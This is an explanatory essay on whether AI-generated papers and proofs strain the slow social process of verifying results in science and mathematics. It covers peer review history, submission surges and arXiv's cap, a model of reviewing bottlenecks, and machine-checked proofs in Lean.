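# Does reliance on AI-generated results slow the gradual verification that science and engineering depend on?

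## How does a claim in science or engineering come to be trusted?

Scientists and engineers come to trust a claim gradually, as other people check it, reproduce it, build on it and teach it to students. Mistakes tend to surface along the way, and the process can take years. Artificial intelligence (AI) strains this process in two ways. AI systems now produce proofs, papers, programs and designs faster than people can check them, and companies replace their AI models so quickly that a study of one model often appears after its successor is on sale. Neither development clearly slows verification, because AI can also help with the checking, and the older process was slower and patchier than its reputation suggests.

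The question concerns two kinds of claim. An AI-generated result is a proof, paper, program, design or finding that an AI system has produced wholly or largely. A capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can or cannot do, such as that a certain model can find security flaws in commercial software. A proof stays the same while people check it, but an AI model may change or be withdrawn from the market before they finish checking a capability claim, which then describes a system nobody uses any more.

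Verification means finding out, by a check independent of the producer, whether a claim is correct. Acceptance means that a community relies on the claim in its further work. Understanding means being able to explain a result and use its method elsewhere, which is more than knowing that the result is correct. These can easily occur separately, although people tend to conflate them in everyday speech. For example, most people who drive over a bridge rely on equations that they have never checked and could not explain.

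### Why checking is social

The sociologist Robert K. Merton's *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942) gave an early account of why scientists check one another. Merton held that the goal of science as an institution was "the extension of certified knowledge", and that scientists served it by following certain norms. They judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. They publish their findings and treat them as common property. They answer to their peers, which limits self-interest. And they practise organised scepticism, suspending judgement on a belief until they have examined it by logic and evidence. Merton thought fraud was rare in science but saw no good evidence that scientists were more honest than other people. He attributed the rarity of fraud to scrutiny by fellow experts, who could test whatever a scientist published and so left little to gain from cheating.

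That explanation works only as far as fellow experts do the testing, and mostly they do not. The philosopher John Hardwig pointed out in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that scientists repeat one another's experiments only when the experiment is important and something about it looks wrong. They take the rest on trust. Hardwig described this trust as person B having good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe some proposition. B's reasons are evidence about A and add nothing to the case for the proposition itself. B may pass the belief on to C, and C to D, but the chain is sound only if it traces back to someone who has the evidence for the proposition.

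Hardwig's example was a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data perhaps another 50. Five groups then went through more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the 99 could not have explained how a given number in the article was obtained. One of them, William Bugg, expected another group to produce a better measurement within three years, and thought the paper would no longer be of general interest within five. A physicist who redid the whole experiment alone would therefore have finished long after interest in the result had passed. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or in such cases only the community as a whole knows it. He granted that people who rely on experts will sometimes be fooled by a false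 one.

In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) observed that no scientist soundly understands more than a tiny fraction of science, but each can judge work close to their own. These areas overlap, so an astronomer is linked to a biologist by a long series of people who can each assess the next, and common standards spread along the links. What Polanyi calls scientific opinion is spread across thousands of people, each of whom holds a fragment of it and endorses the rest at second hand.

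Few people can therefore check any particular claim, however many scientists there are. Checking capacity (the expert time, laboratory time and computing available for verification in a given period) is scarce where a new claim needs it. Scientists conserve it by first asking whether a claim is plausible. Polanyi gave the example of Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist who in 1947 published experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms delivering impossibly large energies to a metal wire. Physicists could find no fault in the experiments, but they didn't believe the results, and nobody thought the experiments worth repeating. Polanyi judged that physics had lost nothing by this, though he accepted that the same habit would sometimes suppress good unorthodox work for a while.

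Even a scientist who wants to check a result may be unable to do it from the published paper. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure, nearly twice the pressure anyone else had reached. It was cheap, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he later did interviews at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports that nobody he spoke to had got a laser working from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or taken on somebody from one.

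Part of the trouble was rivalry. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article should contain enough to prove you had done the work, but never enough for someone else to do it. But much of what the articles left out was tacit knowledge, skill that people have without being able to write it down or without knowing that it matters. Collins gave an example years later in an interview, Physics Today's *Q&A*. A newcomer working from the circuit diagram naturally puts the heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire to the top electrode is then too long, so its inductance is too high and the laser does not work. Someone who has seen a working laser builds a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. One source laboratory also gave the false impression that the electrodes needed very exact machining. This defeated one group entirely, while an American laboratory successfully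 used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Passing on skill like this is part of diffusion, the spread of knowledge and skill from the people who first have it to those who rely on it. It also takes time away from new research. One of the laser's inventors told Collins that invitations to lecture had stopped his development programme for a full year.

Collins's laser study covered a dozen laboratories and one device, which is too little to show that written reports never suffice. Collins did not claim that, and he mentioned a later article on the laser that was unusually detailed, down to manufacturers' part numbers. But the same pattern appears in Collins (2001), *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, which describes a Russian measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal. Others repeated it successfully only about twenty years later, after years of effort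 in which personal contact again mattered. During those two decades, an outsider could not easily have told whether the result was wrong, or right but dependent on an unusual skill.

### How mathematicians come to believe a theorem

A theorem can't be tested by switching it on, as a laser can. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that writing down a proof doesn't settle the matter either. They described a proof as a message that mathematicians come to believe in stages. The author first tries it out on colleagues at a blackboard. If they find no serious fault, a draft circulates, referees review it, and a journal prints it. Readers who are convinced put the argument in their own words, simplify it and look for other proofs of the same result. Gauss alone found at least half a dozen proofs of one law of number theory, and by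 1979 mathematicians had more than fifty. Mathematicians also generalise the theorem and use it in further proofs, and if no contradiction turns up, their confidence grows a little. It grows too when engineers use the theorem in their calculations and the bridge stands. When Paul Cohen introduced a technique called forcing into set theory in the 1960s, hardly anyone understood the proof, but after fifteen years of reinterpretation, graduate students learned it as routine.

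De Millo and colleagues relied largely on examples of errors that had survived careful reading. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours suffice for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. More recently, an American and a Japanese group of topologists had proved contradictory results, so one of the proofs had to be wrong. The groups exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's, and they made no progress until a third group produced another proof that agreed with the Americans. De Millo and colleagues also cited the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year. They said that most are ignored and only a tiny fraction are ever understood and believed by a sizeable group of people. Mathematicians were thus publishing more results than their colleagues could read long before AI began generating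 them.

Some computer scientists hoped to prove by formal logic that a program meets its specification. The three predicted from this that such proofs could not gain credibility gradually, as theorems do, because they run to thousands of lines that nobody will read, simplify or borrow from. People would have to take them on faith or leave them alone. The proofs also don't cover the step in which somebody turns an informal wish into an exact specification. The three thought programmers would do better to imitate engineers, who approach understanding by successive approximations and never take "reliable" to mean "perfect".

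One critic, whose *Letter to the Editor* the same journal printed later in 1979, wrote in retrospect that De Millo and colleagues had made excellent observations but drawn the wrong conclusions about program verification. In the critic's view, they had set a sensible engineering approach against a version of verification that only its most naive advocates defended. The history of the four-color theorem, which Kempe had claimed to prove, has since provided evidence for both sides. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer check too long for any person to repeat by hand, and colleagues argued for years about whether to accept it. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof, written in a language that lets a program check every step. The kernel, the part of the software that accepts or rejects each step, is small enough for specialists to examine closely. According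 to Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, an unrefereed history of proof by a forensic psychiatrist, De Millo and colleagues were right that acceptance is social but wrong about where the social process would end up.

That seems fair. Their description of how mathematicians gain confidence has held up well, and two of the three have restated it as an argument against AI-generated proofs in *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026). But the idea that a proof nobody reads cannot raise anyone's confidence has not held up, at least in mathematics.

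### Four proofs before AI

How long did all this take when people wrote the proofs? The four best-known cases of recent decades differ a great deal.

Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. During refereeing, Nick Katz asked questions that exposed a gap. Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired it about a year later, and the two resulting papers filled an issue of the *Annals of Mathematics* in May 1995. The public imagines refereeing this way, but as Fukui remarks, the circumstances were exceptional, with the best possible readers, the most important result in decades, and worldwide attention.

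Grigori Perelman never submitted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about the shape of three-dimensional spaces, to a journal. He posted it in three preprints in 2002 and 2003. Several teams then spent years checking his arguments, filling in steps and writing long expositions. Mathematicians accept the proof because others were able to write it out for themselves.

Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres, ran to some 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation when he announced it in 1998. After years of work the referees reported that they were "99% certain" and could not check all of the computing. Hales had by then lost patience with the review and in 2003 started a project to write the whole argument as a formal proof. The main paper came out in 2005 with the referees' caveat attached; the formal proof was finished in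 August 2014, sixteen years after the announcement. (In November 2026, by contrast, the same kind of check certified an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis within about a day.)

In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted four papers in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture, a statement about how the prime factors of whole numbers behave under addition. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap in the proof that they believed no small change could fix. Mochizuki rejected their reading. In 2021 his institute's journal, of which he is chief editor, published the papers after a special committee that excluded him made the decision. Publication did not resolve the disagreement, and the mathematical community has not accepted the proof.

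The time from announcement to a settled verdict ranged from under two years to sixteen, and there is still no agreed verdict on Mochizuki's proof. The length of the proofs alone does not explain this range. Perelman's readers could restate his argument in their own terms, but two leading experts who read Mochizuki's said that a step was missing.

These proofs also got the most attention, and less prominent ones are checked less thoroughly. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, discovered years after publication that a key lemma in one of his important papers was false. He concluded that such errors survive because nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail. A whole field can also accept a result before it has been fully verified. Mathematicians announced in 1983 that they had completed the classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry,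 but one case stayed open until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages.

### Referees and replications

Many journals made peer review routine only in the second half of the twentieth century, though many readers take "peer-reviewed" to mean "verified" and suppose that it has always been so. The historian Melinda Baldwin's *In referees we trust?* (Physics Today, 2017) describes how Einstein took offence in 1936 when the editor of *Physical Review* sent one of his papers to an outside expert. He said he had not authorised anyone to show it to specialists before printing, and took the paper elsewhere. The journal had not sent out his earlier and more provocative paper on quantum mechanics with Podolsky and Rosen, and it made refereeing of every paper its official policy only in the 1960s. *Science* and the *Journal of the American Medical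 Association* did not referee routinely until after the 1950s, according to *Biomedical publishing*, a history of medical journals. *From mouthpiece of an emerging specialty to voice for high-quality research* dates the change to 1973 at *Nature* and 1976 at *The Lancet*. Baldwin told The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Rise of Peer Review* (2018) that many commercial journals did not adopt it until well into the 1970s and even the 1980s.

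The early history of peer review is disputed. Gingras (2017), in *Peer review as conflict*, answered Baldwin by citing Royal Society minutes of 1665, and distinguished having the idea of peer review from applying it systematically. Nobody seems to dispute that peer review became compulsory late. Relativity, quantum mechanics and most of classical physics were accepted largely without it.

Learned societies introduced peer review to avoid printing something embarrassing, not to test whether papers were true. In the 1970s, American scientists used it to defend their public funding against Congress. The biologist Michael Eisen, quoted in Physics Today, says peer review now means that between one and four people have read the paper and seen no major problems. In mathematics it can mean less. Melvyn Nathanson, a number theorist cited by Fukui, thought that most papers in refereed journals are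 not really refereed. Expectations have still risen. *The changing forms and expectations of peer review* describes a growing wish to treat the scientific literature, formerly a collection of research reports, as a database of established knowledge.

A 2015 project in psychology showed how far a literature can fall short of that. The Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, repeated 100 published experiments. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance alone would seldom produce, but only 36% of the replications found one. This does not show that the remaining findings were false. A replication can miss a real effect through bad luck, differences in its subjects or, as with the sapphire measurements, lack of skill. But the original papers had all passed peer review and other researchers had been citing them, and nobody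 could say which would hold up until the project repeated them. Any judgement about how AI affects verification has to start from this baseline, in which much of the work in circulation had never been independently checked.

### Three meanings of "slows"

"AI slows verification" can mean that each claim takes longer to verify, counting from the announcement of a result to an independent check that settles whether it is correct. For the Kepler conjecture, that took sixteen years. This is the most natural meaning, but measuring it can mislead. A claim that nobody ever checks has no verification time, so a field that checks only its famous results will seem to verify claims quickly.

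The statement can also mean that fewer claims are independently confirmed each year. That number depends on the capacity for checking and on how people use it. It would fall if experts spent their time sifting bad manuscripts, and rise if AI took over part of the checking.

Slower verification can also mean that a smaller share of circulating claims has been independently checked. That share depends as much on the number of new claims as on the number of checks.

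The amount of verified knowledge, the share of results checked, and the time it takes to verify a claim can move in different directions. Suppose a field produces 1,000 results a year and checks 200 of them. AI then raises output to 10,000, and better tools raise the number of checks to 400. If the same proportion of checked results turn out correct, the field gains twice as much verified knowledge per year, but the share it checks falls from 20% to 4%. The time per claim could rise or fall, depending on whether checkers take results in order of arrival or pick out the important ones. Someone who relies only on verified results has more of them to use, although a paper picked at random is less likely to have been checked.

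The time it takes to check a claim matters especially when the claim is about what an AI model can do, because people use each model for only a limited time. If a careful study of a model takes a year and users move on to the next one after six months, the study may be sound but arrive too late for the people who had to decide whether to rely on that model.

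## What happens when results become cheap to produce and checking does not?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?* (2025), argue that AI can make individual researchers faster and still slow science as a whole. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they consider, stayed level or slowed. They expect AI to widen this gap, because it speeds up paper production and they don't think science is short of papers. They compare this to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth.

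Progress is much harder to count than papers, so the evidence for the gap is indirect. In one survey, scientists compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s and rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, although research had grown far larger. Economists have found that each researcher now contributes less to faster chips, higher crop yields and longer lives. The share of Nobel-winning discoveries made within the twenty years before the prize fell from 90% around 1970 to 50% by 2015, which could mean that great discoveries have become rarer or that people take longer to recognise them. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that all such measures have flaws. They are confident that science makes less progress for its money and effort than it used to, but less sure that total progress has slowed.

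Extra papers do harm because readers who ignore them end up ignoring good papers too. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Chu and Evans, who found that when a field publishes a great deal, scholars fall back on papers that are already famous, and new ideas have difficulty getting noticed. Universities also hire and promote people partly by counting their papers, which rewards safe projects. A rival explanation is that scientists made the easy discoveries first, in which case the volume of papers is less to blame. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this as only part of the explanation, because new fields with their own easy discoveries keep opening up.

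Another part of their argument doesn't depend on what caused the slowdown. Most uses of AI in research involve writing software, and scientists are bad at checking software. Referees don't normally review the code behind a paper, and often they couldn't. The data and code were never shared for 93% of 1,800 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share them. Even before chatbots, misuse of machine learning had led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. Such errors can take years to surface, and other researchers build on them in the meantime.

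Several other writers share the worry. *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), an article in *Science*, describes publishers putting more human effort into checking AI-generated papers, which makes publishing slower and more expensive. The essay *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* covers later research by Evans and other colleagues, which found that scientists who use AI write more papers, attract more citations and win promotion sooner, but that their work clusters on a smaller set of topical questions. The essay stresses that these are associations, since ambitious scientists may have taken up AI first. The leaders of AI companies take the other side. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, a forecast that Blekhman quotes and disputes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*.

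One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that it treated AI as much like the language models of July 2025, whereas the company leaders were talking about very different future systems. This is a fair reply to the passages about faulty code, since a better system makes fewer mistakes. It is a weaker reply to the toll-booth argument, because a more capable AI produces more results to check, unless it also does the checking.

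### A queue with a fixed number of checkers

Suppose a field receives 1,000 papers a month and its experts can check 1,000 a month. If submissions rise steadily to 2,000 a month over two years and the number of experts stays the same, about 12,000 papers will be waiting by then. Checking those takes the experts a year, so a new paper waits a year for its turn. Even if submissions then stay at 2,000 a month, the backlog grows by another 1,000 each month, and a year later the wait is two years.

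At real journals the queue doesn't grow like this, because editors reject many papers without sending them to a referee and some authors give up. The wait stays short, but the experts check only half of what arrives, and the effect on knowledge depends on which half. Suppose that before the increase, 300 of the 1,000 monthly papers were good enough to pass a careful check, so the field confirmed 300 good papers a month. The table gives the number it confirms once submissions have doubled, with the experts still checking 1,000.

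| | Editors choose 1,000 papers at random | Editors spot 80% of the good papers | Editors spot every good paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good papers double to 600 | 300 | 480 | 600 |
| All the extra papers are weak, so 300 are good | 150 | 240 | 300 |

If checking capacity stays fixed, doubling submissions can halve the number of confirmed results or double it, depending on how many of the extra papers are good and how well editors choose which ones to check. If good papers increase as fast as weak ones, editors could choose at random and the field would still confirm as many results as before. If all the extra papers are weak, even perfect selection would only keep the number from falling.

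Editors have to go by visible signs of quality, such as how much a paper attempts and how much work went into it. AI makes those signs less useful because the same work now takes little effort.

### How weak papers come to resemble strong ones

*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) uses a mathematical model of peer review to examine what happens when results become easier to produce but not easier to check. The number of researchers in the model is fixed and each submits one paper, so any problems that arise have a cause other than a backlog of submissions.

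Researchers know how promising their own projects are, but the editor can see only a paper's scope, meaning how much it attempts. A broader paper can be more valuable to science, but it takes more work to produce and longer to review. In Achim's worked example, a sound idea that is twice as broad takes twice as long to confirm on average, and reviewers never confirm a bad idea, however long they spend on it.

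The editor announces a menu in advance. Each item pairs a scope with a review depth, which is how intensively reviewers will examine a paper of that scope, and researchers pick the item that suits them best. The model assumes that researchers gain the scientific value that review establishes, minus the cost of producing the paper, so they want deep review. This assumption is generous to authors, although a paper does carry more weight after surviving a tough review. The editor designs the menu to establish as much total scientific value as possible with the reviewing hours available. Achim calls this total "verified knowledge".

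Those hours come from volunteers. Reviewers decide how much time to give before they know which papers they will get, so they go by how much an average hour of reviewing achieves. If they supply T hours and these establish verified knowledge V, they keep adding hours until

C′(T) = φ × V/T

where C′(T) is what one more hour costs them and φ is how much they care about contributing. Achim assumes that AI lowers the cost of producing a broad paper and leaves the cost of an hour's reviewing unchanged.

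Now take just two kinds of researcher, weak and strong. The editor would like to give strong projects a broad scope and valuable scrutiny. This works only if weak researchers don't choose the same item, which requires

v(S) − v(W) ≤ c(S) − c(W)

Here v(S) and v(W) are the values to a weak researcher of the items meant for strong and weak researchers, and c(S) and c(W) are that weak researcher's costs of producing the corresponding papers. Posing as a strong researcher must cost a weak one at least as much as it brings in.

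Suppose a weak researcher gains 3 units from passing as a strong one, and doing so requires ten extra analyses that each take 0.5 units of effort. The total effort is 5 units, which exceeds the gain, so weak researchers don't try. If AI then cuts the effort per analysis to 0.1 units, the total falls to 1, and weak researchers start submitting papers that look like the strong ones. The editor could deter them again by demanding 30 extra analyses from anyone who wants better treatment, but reviewers would have to check all 30. Achim proves that as the effort of producing analyses falls towards zero, maintaining any fixed difference in treatment eventually takes more reviewing time than any finite budget allows.

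The editor can also make it less tempting for weak researchers to imitate strong ones by reviewing strong papers less deeply, or make weak researchers more content by reviewing weak papers more deeply. Both options misdirect reviewers' time, since an extra hour on a strong paper would establish more than an hour on a weak one, but shifting time to strong papers would invite imitation. Sometimes the best remaining policy is to stop sorting papers and review them all to the same depth.

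Achim's main theorem is that beyond some threshold, making papers easier to produce cannot raise verified knowledge and may lower it, even if the editor always chooses the best possible menu. Once papers are easy enough to produce, the only remaining constraint on how the editor sorts researchers is the temptation for weak ones to pose as strong. The best menu at some late date would therefore also have worked slightly earlier, when papers were a little harder to produce and posing was a little less attractive. It would have required the same reviewing hours and produced the same result, so the best menu at the earlier date must have been at least as good.

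Reviewers then add to the loss by offering fewer hours, because they notice that an average hour achieves less. In a simple case of Achim's formula, where 1% more reviewing time would bring 0.5% more verified knowledge, a 3% loss at constant hours becomes about 4% once reviewers have cut back. The decline stops if the editor ends up treating everyone alike. It continues indefinitely under an additional condition, roughly that strong researchers' projects still take relatively little effort to check in a broad format.

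All of this reverses if the editor can observe quality directly. Nobody can then pose as a strong researcher, and the editor can spend reviewing time where it achieves most. When papers become easier to produce, more projects are worth the effort, and verified knowledge and reviewing time both rise or hold steady. So in Achim's model, easier production does damage only because quality is hidden. AI pushes editors from the right-hand columns of the table above towards the left.

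### Fees, better screening and better tools

If hidden quality is the problem, an obvious remedy is to reveal some of it before review starts. Achim suggests using evidence about a project's methods, or a first screening that reveals more than a scope check does. Authors must be unable to fake the evidence, which becomes more valuable as results become easier to produce. Better checking tools reduce the hours that a given depth of review takes. Achim mentions automatic checks of calculations, code, replications and formal proofs. Both changes let the editor establish more in the same hours, and reviewers respond by offering at least as much time as before.

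Journals could also discourage weak researchers from posing as strong by charging a submission fee that rises with a paper's scope. In the example above, a surcharge of 2 units on the broader paper would bring the cost of posing back up to 3, with no extra analyses for anyone to check. A flat fee would not have this effect because it is the same whichever paper a researcher submits, though it may put some people off submitting at all. Few journals use anything like a scope-based fee. Achim cites a census of 500 economics journals in which 22.6% charged a submission fee, with a median of $143, and says that such fees are typically flat. Submission fees also weigh more on researchers with less money.

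A more radical idea is to let authors buy reviewing time at a market price. Each author would then pay the full cost of the checking they ask for, and cheaper production would never reduce the total benefit net of costs. But somebody would have to check the quality of the reviews, because paying reviewers by the hour or by the report doesn't reward care.

Achim doesn't estimate how easy production has to become before the decline begins, so peer review may be well short of that point or already past it. There is also no measurement of verified knowledge to test the prediction against. The prediction depends heavily on the assumption that AI doesn't change how much effort reviewing takes, which fails if AI can take over some of the work (though AI-written reviews might also displace genuine effort). The model treats authors and reviewers as separate people. In reality they overlap, and Achim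 thinks this would make the bottleneck worse, since people who write more papers have less time to review. The model also leaves out what happens after peer review, including replication and later use.

Less verified knowledge would not necessarily leave society worse off, either. Achim shows that the money and effort saved by cheaper research could outweigh the loss.

### Submissions and the arXiv cap

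The number of submissions has jumped. According to publishers' figures collected by Achim, Elsevier received about 3.5 million articles in 2024 and more than 4.2 million in 2025, a rise of about 20%, and Springer Nature's submissions grew by more than 30%, to 3.1 million. For comparison, the number of scientific publications grew by roughly 4–6% a year over much of the twentieth century. The comparison isn't exact, because a paper that one journal rejects and another considers counts as two submissions and at most one publication.

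The best monthly figures come from arXiv, a server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris 2026), an announcement on arXiv's blog, reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled over the first eight years and again over the next two. Most of the recent growth came late, since the September 2026 figure was some 70% above the 2025 average of about 23,700 a month, calculated from the annual total that Achim cites.

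Boboris says AI tools are helping to drive the increase, and it is hard to think of anything else that could have had such a large effect so quickly. But a count of papers can't show how their authors wrote them. Submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in the two years, according to Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's policy, and some of that growth must come from more people studying AI. Growth in arXiv's other categories is better evidence. They roughly doubled over the same period, according to 闻乐 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. This doesn't prove that AI tools contributed to the increase, but it shows a sharp change at the time when they became much better at research.

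arXiv's moderators don't referee papers. They are mostly volunteers who decide whether a submission is suitable for the site, which is a much lighter check than verification. Even so, they and the staff are struggling. September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, and arXiv complains of thin papers and of "salami" papers, in which authors slice one study into several. Other servers have had similar trouble. Cohen (2026), the director of the social science server SocArXiv, describes how it turned away most papers on AI topics for about three months from November 2025 to relieve its moderators.

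arXiv first went after carelessness. In July 2026 CERN Courier (2026) reported that authors who submit unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension. The telltale signs include references to papers that don't exist and instructions that the model left in the text, such as a reminder to fill in the real numbers. Then, on 1 October, arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a month in all fields. Rejected papers count towards the limit, since they take up moderators' time too. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what good practice with AI should be.

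Despite the cap, submissions to arXiv rose 4% from September to October, reaching a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This doesn't show that the cap had no effect, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it, and one month is a short trial. The cap is also easy to get around because it applies only to the person who submits a paper. Large collaborations can have different members submit, as the blogger telescoper (2026) predicted the day after the cap took effect.

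Avasthi objects to the whole approach. A researcher with AI tools and an automated laboratory can now get from a question to a result in days, but the cap makes the amount of science that enters the record depend on how many hours volunteers have. arXiv could reply that somebody has to look at the papers, but Avasthi has identified a weakness. The cap sorts papers by how many their submitter has already sent in that month, which is a poor guide to their quality. In the terms of the earlier table, this is closer to drawing lots than to spotting the good papers. A researcher with four sound papers has to hold two back, while two people with one bad paper each can submit theirs.

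### Referees and polished writing

Achim's model predicts that reviewers withdraw as their time achieves less, but the industry data Achim cites, from a major submission system, suggest that the total supply of reviews held steady or grew slightly. The share of review invitations that people accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024, while the number of invitations more than doubled. For every 100 invitations editors sent in 2018, people accepted 43, and for the 200 or more they sent in 2024, people accepted at least 44. Editors therefore had to ask twice as often to get about the same number of reviews.

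The decline also began too early for AI to have started it. At six journals in ecology and evolution, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. The industry figures stop in 2024, before the steepest rise in submissions. They support the idea that reviewing has failed to keep pace with the number of papers, which is the assumption behind the queue, but they are not evidence that AI has driven reviewers away.

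Evidence about individual researchers comes closer to showing a cause than a server's monthly total does, because it ties the increase in output to the people who use the tools. A 2025 study by Kusumegi and colleagues, which Achim cites, estimated that scientists produced between 24% and 89% more manuscripts after they started using large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), depending on the field and the researcher. Some of these scientists may have been about to write more anyway, for example because a project was nearly finished, in which case the estimate is too high.

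The same study's finding about quality matters more for Achim's argument. More sophisticated writing went with a better chance of later publication in manuscripts that people wrote themselves, but with a worse chance in those written with a language model's help. Writing that used to take skill and effort now took little of either, and it no longer pointed to good work. This is a correlation, and publication reflects the judgment of editors and referees, so the finding can't show which papers were correct. Polish is also less useful to science than scope. Editors who learn to distrust fine prose lose little by ignoring it, but they can't ignore how much a paper attempts. Still, this is the best evidence so far that editors are losing one of the signs of quality they used to rely on.

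Researchers spend some of the time AI saves them on checking its output. In a 2026 survey by Codreanu and colleagues, 46% of the scientists who said AI saved them time reported spending more than a quarter of the savings this way. These are their own estimates. Researchers' checks on their own papers should catch some errors, but they aren't verification. A scientist who saves ten hours and spends three of them checking has seven left, and may well use them to write another paper that somebody else will have to check.

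## How fast can a machine-checked proof be trusted?

Software can do the most laborious part of refereeing a mathematical proof, which is judging whether each step follows from earlier ones. This can take a person months for a 200-page proof. If the author supplies a formal proof, a computer can do it instead, and anyone who doubts the result can rerun the check. People still have to make sure that the theorem stated in the file is the one they wanted. Experts have sometimes done this years in advance, but in other cases nobody does it.

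### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013, is the most popular one among mathematicians. Its users maintain a shared library called Mathlib. The library has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, a post by Hales (2026), who proved the Kepler conjecture. Anyone writing a new proof can use the library's theorems without proving them again.

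A theorem in Lean consists of a formal statement, which is the exact claim being proved, and a proof. The proof is a set of instructions from which Lean builds a long chain of elementary logical steps. Lean's kernel checks this chain and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules. The outcome doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI system that produced it.

The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what people take it to mean. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean as a claim about all natural numbers a, b and c. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ =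 0³, so that claim is false. Lean would accept it as a well-formed statement but reject every attempt to prove it.

However, the opposite could be proved in one line by setting a, b and c to 0 and n to 3. The kernel would rightly accept this, because it is a valid proof that the statement in the file is false. An author who had overlooked the zeros could then mistakenly claim a machine-checked refutation of Fermat's Last Theorem.

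An early Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis nearly had the same kind of flaw. The hypothesis is about where the zeta function equals zero. The function has no value at s = 1, but functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Lean's version had one there that nobody had chosen. Fukui recounts how Buzzard and a colleague, Ellenberg, noticed that the formal statement depended on this value. If it had been zero, the hypothesis as written would have been trivially false. Two other mathematicians worked out that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes s = 1.

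DeMillo and Lipton argue that definitions go wrong in this way all the time, and that formal proof only hides the problem. They cite Euler's formula that in any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. Euler was thinking of solids without holes, but the concepts needed to exclude the others didn't exist in 1750. The result is 0 for a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a cavity inside. Mathematicians took another century to find a definition that made the formula correct.

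The example partly undercuts their argument. Lean would have rejected any proof of the formula for all solids, which would have exposed the bad definition early. But the kernel gives no such warning when a faulty definition makes a theorem too easy to prove.

### Four tests for "checked in Lean"

Buzzard proposes four questions to ask before believing that Lean has confirmed a theorem, especially if an AI system wrote the code:

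1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that the author claims?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not some other one?
4. Is the proof itself valid?

A Lean expert can often compare a theorem's formal statement with the original by reading a few lines, but only if Mathlib already contains the definitions. Mathlib doesn't yet have all the definitions needed for the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, and one attempt to state the conjecture in Lean adds more than 10,000 lines. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the formal statement uses about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom had managed to prove it. This is reasonable, since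 a mistake in the list of groups would probably make the theorem false, but it is weaker evidence than an expert's reading of the definitions.

A proof can be difficult to compile because of its size. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also advises running AI-written code in isolation, because it could in theory delete the user's files. *Did you prove it?*, a set of guidelines from the Lean community, warns that a project may compile without errors because the file with the main theorem isn't among those that Lean compiles.

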